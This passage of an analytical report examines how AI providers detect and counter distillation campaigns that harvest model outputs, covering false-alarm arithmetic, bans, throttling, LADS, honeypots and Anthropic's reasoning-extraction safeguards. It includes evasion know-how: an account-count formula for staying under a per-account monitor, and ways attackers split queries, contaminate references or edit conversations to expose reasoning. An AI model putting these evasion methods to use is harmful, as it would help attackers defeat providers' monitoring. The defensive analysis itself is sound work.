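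A fixed reference from a period the provider trusts can't absorb a later campaign, but it goes out of date. In the earlier weeks, where gradual growth had cut detection to 12%, a fixed reference raised it to 44%, with false alarms in 5.2% of harmless windows. If the fixed and updated references increasingly disagree, either customers have changed or a campaign has entered the updated reference, and someone has to find out which. Liu and colleagues also recommend controlling what enters the reference. The provider could, for example, leave out accounts too new to trust.

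Tests should also check whether a few conspicuous accounts can keep the detector from finding the rest of a campaign. In one of Khilar's tests, the first version flagged five such accounts and none of the other 45. Hollowing still found about half of those 45, because it gives no extra weight to accounts with unusually strong patterns. A provider that measures only how often the detector raises an alarm would miss this weakness, so it should also count how many colluding accounts each alarm identifies.

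### Starting from accounts that are already linked

Payment, device or network records can solve much of the problem of choosing which accounts to test together. If a provider forms a traffic window from accounts that these records link, the attack's share of that window may rise from 1% to 25% or more. The MMD signal grows with the square of the share, so a rise from 1% to 25% makes it 625 times as strong.

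Accounts already linked to each other can also help find others in the same campaign. Khilar gave the detector 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts, as if other records had linked them, and then added the 50 accounts whose hollowed fingerprints were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the detector alone had often failed. Khilar knew the campaign's size, which made the test easier than real use, and assumed that all the links were correct.

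The provider can also start from query evidence. When an alarm identifies a few accounts with high confidence, the provider has a reason to examine their payment records and can begin the timing tests described earlier with those accounts.

In the study of request timing, Khilar also gives a formula for how many accounts a campaign needs to avoid a monitor that tests the content of each account separately. Suppose each query adds a small amount of evidence *ε*, measured in standard deviations. After *v* queries, the evidence against an account is about *ε*√*v*. If the alarm sounds at *z* standard deviations, a campaign of *n* queries needs at least

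*nε*² / *z*² accounts

to stay below it. With *ε* = 0.1 and *z* = 3, each account can send about 900 queries before an alarm, so a million queries need about 1,100 accounts. The monitor acts like a cumulative budget for suspicious queries, as long as the provider keeps the evidence. If the provider links ten of the accounts and tests their queries together, the allowance of 900 covers all ten, or 90 each.

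But adding accounts because their queries are similar will also bring in harmless ones. In Khilar's test, the list contained 15 known accounts and 50 added ones, but the campaign had only 50 accounts in total. At least 15 of the 65 accounts on the list were therefore harmless.

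## Acting on an alarm

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate monitor may flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 of them colluding, and a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 4,500 colluding accounts and 9,950 harmless ones, so only 31% of the flags are right. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it flags 995 harmless accounts, and 82% of the flags are right. In general,

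share of flags that are right = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of accounts that collude, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If only 500 accounts collude, the share falls back to 31% even at the lower false-alarm rate.

False alarms also accumulate when the monitor runs every week. If a weekly test flags 0.1% of honest accounts and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of them at least once in a year. In Khilar's 17 later weeks of chatbot traffic, a weekly alarm went off within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs with no campaign. In practice, false alarms probably fall repeatedly on the same customers, whose legitimate work looks unusual. A provider can avoid flagging them again by recording which accounts it has cleared, but the clearance should expire because somebody may buy or steal the account.

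### Review and appeals

If each account takes 15 minutes to review, the 14,450 flags in the first example would take one person about 3,600 hours, or two years of work. The 5,495 flags at the lower false-alarm rate would take about nine months.

Review helps most when the reviewer considers evidence that the monitor did not use. A reviewer who only rereads the same prompts will probably agree with the monitor, but payment records or a short exchange of emails may explain why the prompts are similar. If reviewers clear 95% of the harmless accounts and confirm 90% of the colluding ones, 4,050 colluding accounts and about 500 harmless ones would still be flagged, and 89% of those flags would be correct. But staff would have examined the records, and perhaps the prompts, of 9,950 customers who had done nothing wrong.

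A provider that bans first and reviews only appeals saves itself work but harms the customers it wrongly bans. Suppose half of those customers appeal, along with a tenth of the colluding accounts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the provider receives about 5,400 appeals, 92% of them justified, and another 4,975 honest customers leave without appealing. At 0.1%, it receives about 950 appeals, of which only 52% are justified. As the false-alarm rate falls, the provider receives fewer appeals, but they are harder to judge because a larger share comes from attackers.

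Customers can answer an accusation only if they know what it is, but a detailed explanation shows an attacker which signal to avoid. A provider might therefore name the general problem, such as several accounts running the same job, and ask what the job is for.

Khilar recommends that an alarm prompt human review, and that action against an account be taken only after that review. The case for review is strongest when the action is hardest to undo.

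| Response | What it costs an attacker | What it costs an honest customer flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A replacement account and the time to move work to it | All service until an appeal succeeds |
| Throttling | Time, or more accounts | Slow service, which matters most to heavy users |
| Identity check on suspicion | A convincing identity for each flagged account | Delay and private documents, and the account if the check fails |
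| Restricted answers | The most useful training material | A feature, such as access to the model's reasoning |
| Altered answers | Worse training material, or the work of checking it | Worse answers with no explanation |

### Bans

Banning an account leaves the operator's other accounts working. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, new accounts replaced the banned ones "within hours", according to Just Security.

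Faster bans force an attacker to use more accounts. 许 (2026) writes in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, about 860 exchanges a day, an account that lasted two hours would deliver about 72 exchanges, and collecting 151 million would take 2.1 million accounts. However, only some of the bans were this fast, and an attacker could use each account at a higher rate before it was banned.

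A provider may also have a reason to wait until it can close a whole group of accounts together. Closing them one by one warns the operator, who then has more spare accounts to move to. But if 1,000 known accounts each send 860 requests a day, the provider gives away about 6 million answers during a week spent looking for the rest.

OpenAI has also relied on bans, closing tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks of 2026, according to 新智元. If it closed 20,000 accounts every week, more than 10,000 honest customers would lose their accounts in a year even if only 1% of the closures were mistakes.

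A mistaken ban can stop a product that a company has built on the model. If the suspicious traffic comes from a stolen key, the account's owner is a victim, and the provider can cancel the key and leave the account open.

### Throttling and identity checks on suspicion

Throttling means slowing an account's requests or lowering its limit. The provider can reverse it in seconds, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. Like any cap, throttling hardly affects a relay's accounts. It affects honest customers with large jobs the most, and they are also the most likely to look like attackers.

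In the first example, asking only flagged accounts for proof of identity would spare 98.6% of customers, whereas a routine check would burden everyone. If a fifth of the 9,950 harmless customers gave up or lacked the right documents, the provider would still lose about 2,000 of them. Even if a customer passes the check, the provider has to decide whether the customer's explanation fits the traffic.

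### Testing whether throttled work moves

Throttling can also produce evidence that accounts are coordinated. Khilar proposes that a provider throttle a suspected group of accounts only during randomly chosen blocks of time. If other accounts become busier whenever the group slows down, somebody is probably moving work from the group to them.

Choosing the throttled weeks privately and at random protects the test from ordinary changes in traffic, such as holidays, because these can't depend on the choice. Suppose the provider throttles in six weeks out of twelve. It could have chosen the six weeks in 924 ways, and if throttling has no effect, the other accounts would have sent the same traffic whichever it chose. The provider can therefore calculate, for each of the 924 choices, how much busier the other accounts were in the chosen weeks than in the rest. If throttling has no effect, the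 probability that the real choice gives one of the nine largest increases is below 1%.

The test compares throttled weeks with unthrottled ones and doesn't require a record of normal traffic from before the campaign, so an attacker gains no advantage against it by slowly contaminating that record.

In simulations with the chatbot logs, the test caught every campaign that reassigned throttled work, without excess false alarms when ordinary traffic changed. A campaign that waited for the throttle to end would not leave the trace that the test detects, but it would be delayed.

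However, the test also flags 82–98% of runs by harmless teams whose software uses failover, meaning that it switches to another account when one slows down so that the product keeps working. Since the test flags 100% of campaigns that move work, a positive result barely helps to distinguish them from these teams. It is good evidence that one party controls the accounts, but almost no evidence of what that party is doing.

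The test is also slow. With eight weekly blocks there would be only 70 ways to choose four of them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance with a probability of 1.4%. Khilar's twelve weekly blocks take almost three months, about as long as Alibaba needed for its 151 million exchanges. During that time the provider degrades service for any honest customer in the suspected group. The test is therefore better for settling a doubtful link between accounts than for stopping a campaign.

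### Making pooled answers less useful

Another approach leaves every account open and makes answers from many accounts less useful when somebody combines them.

Dubiński and colleagues proposed an early version, *Bucks for Buckets* (B4B), in 2023. It protects encoders sold as a service, which turn an image into a list of numbers for the customer's own software to use. An honest customer usually has one task, so their lists cover a small part of the possible range, while someone copying the encoder has to cover much more. B4B divides the range into buckets, estimates how many each customer has reached, and adds more noise to the answers as that number grows.

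An attacker could keep each account's coverage low by splitting the queries across accounts, so B4B also transforms each account's lists differently. Lists within one account stay usable because they all undergo the same transformation, but lists from different accounts aren't compatible. An attacker could work out how they correspond by sending the same inputs from both accounts, which would take extra queries. The transformation would not work for a chatbot, because its customers need to read the answers.

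Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, developed a method, LADS, that does work for text. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. LADS sorts queries into topics and sets

seed = *S*(*i*, *a*ᵢ),

where *i* is the topic, *a*ᵢ is how many queries the account has sent on that topic, and *S* is a secret function that never gives the same seed for two different pairs. Somebody with one account gets a new seed every time, so the answers are as varied and as good as before. But when two accounts each ask their third question about fractions, they get the same seed, and if the questions are alike the answers will be alike too. The second account then adds little to the attacker's training data.

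In the simplest case, without topics, Diao and colleagues bound the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data. For *K* accounts that send *T* queries each, the bound is proportional to 1/√(*KT*) with ordinary sampling and to 1/√*T* with LADS. With LADS, fifty accounts therefore have the same bound as one, about seven times as large as the bound for fifty accounts with ordinary sampling.

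For topics, the theorem guarantees a large effect only when the campaign touches far fewer topics than it has accounts. The tests on text used 7,500 or 20,000 topics, so their results are better evidence than the theorem. Diao and colleagues had a large model answer ten phrasings of each question and trained smaller models on the answers. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave phrasings in the same topic a shared seed with a probability of 70%.

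| Test and student model | Before training | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School maths, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition maths, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition maths, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The student models still kept 56–81% of the improvement. Using ten phrasings of one question also favours the defence, because an attacker who asked ten different questions would lose less of that improvement.

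Results for images depended heavily on how much randomness the accounts shared. In a test with a million queries from 50 accounts, Diao and colleagues scored how far the student's pictures differed from real photographs, so a lower score meant better pictures. The score was 8.5 without the defence. With it, the score was 9.2 when the accounts shared 70% of the randomness and the server sorted queries by topic with 70% reliability, and 21.1 when both figures were 90%.

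Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS weakens as a campaign covers more topics, and that an attacker who worked out the sorting could avoid much of the overlap. LADS would probably do little against a relay, because a relay's customers ask about all sorts of topics.

A provider can use LADS without suspecting anybody, which avoids false accusations. Honest users with several accounts still get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving researchers who run large evaluations a separate route without shared seeds. Users with only one account may also notice an effect. If thirty students each ask the model the same homework question as their first on that topic, they all get the same answer, and their teacher may conclude that they copied from each other.

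### Knowledge honeypots

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence meant to waste the attacker's queries. It targets extraction software that chooses its next question from the names and terms in earlier answers. For medicine and for finance, Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 questions whose answers are true but useless to the attacker, such as details of obsolete medical theories. They kept a topic only if training a test model on it hardly improved the model's results.

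The system scores each query for suspicion based on its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the server adds a sentence mentioning one of the prepared topics to its normal answer. If the attacker's software sends a query about that topic, the answer refers to three more.

Dai and Dong attacked GPT-4.1 with 100 to 2,000 queries on medicine, finance and law. The defence reduced the copies' agreement with the original by 6.2% on average and did not lower accuracy for honest users. This small reduction depends on an attacker who uses the answers to choose later queries. Software that works through a fixed list is much harder to divert, and a relay's customers choose their own questions. Splitting the queries among separate sessions also delays the defence.

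The evidence that honest users are safe is limited, because the harmless queries came from standard test collections. With the published weights, anyone who keeps asking questions of eight or more tokens will eventually pass the threshold, even without using a suspicious word. A medical student revising for an exam could start to receive remarks about abandoned theories of disease, though these would do less harm than a wrong answer because they would be true.

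### Altering answers on suspicion

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly "alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that attackers gain less from a campaign.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shows how a provider might do this. A language model gives every candidate word a probability before choosing one. The method uses a stand-in student model to shift these probabilities towards words that are still plausible but less useful for training a student. At the same accuracy for the original model, students learned significantly less from these answers than from answers that were only made more random. The provider can increase the effect, but the original model then makes more mistakes.

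Later work found that the alterations were not very subtle. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes made the model switch to another language while reasoning about an English question, and that it increased the cost of running the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that such signs make altered reasoning statistically distinguishable from normal reasoning and erode users' trust.

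Attackers are also better prepared than honest customers to notice faulty answers. According to the joint advisory, the companies it accuses have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. An honest customer has little reason to run such checks and may put a faulty answer straight into a program or a report.

Base rates make this objection stronger. In the first example, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 69% of the customers who received altered answers would be honest. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, while a customer who secretly receives worse answers would probably blame the model. Openly refusing a request, or leaving out the model's reasoning, hinders the attacker without misleading anybody.

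### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

Anthropic chose mainly to restrict access to reasoning. In October 2026, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

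The figure therefore covers only the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, not accounts, requests or final answers, so Anthropic's one-line summary, a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", is too broad. Anthropic can also count only the distillers it has identified, and some of those may have moved to other companies' models. The range is also wide. An operator who used to extract 6.4 billion tokens of reasoning in a month would need ten months to extract the same amount after a 90% reduction, and more than eight years after a 99% reduction.

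Anthropic protects the reasoning because it makes especially good training material. 许 describes a test in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models repair real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such an advantage can largely disappear once the student also learns by trial and error. Summaries also have drawbacks for honest readers, since *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that they can introduce errors and hide important steps.

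The defence includes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 gives its false-alarm rate as below 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. If that is a rate per request, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. A coding agent that makes 1,000 requests during a job could have up to one wrongly blocked on average, which is a nuisance but much less serious than losing the account.

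Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Repeated attempts now cost the attacker money, but customers blocked by mistake also pay for answers they don't receive. If every request costs the same, mistakes add at most 0.1% to honest customers' bills on average, though customers whose work resembles extraction will pay more.

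Another part of the defence applies even to customers who are not under suspicion. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the server now rejects the request if the earlier conversation has been changed, because distillers commonly edit it to expose the reasoning.

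Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten old messages and save space, insert reminders or change the tools available to the model. They can rewrite their software, use Anthropic's replacement features, or let the server drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic recommends the last option only as a temporary measure and warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

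On four models, including Opus 5.5, the rule covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This makes older accounts more attractive to buy or steal. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it works even where Anthropic can't see who the customer is.

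On several models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it through the same organisation, can now use it. This makes bans more effective, since a banned operator can't easily use a new account to continue saved conversations. An honest customer who changes accounts during a task doesn't get an error, but the next response is slower and may cost more.

These defences have also cost Anthropic revenue. It reportedly turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and described the lost revenue as meaningful. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. A provider that does nothing keeps that revenue and avoids the expense of defence. Anthropic has urged other developers and hosting companies to act too, because distillers it turns away can move to a less protected model.
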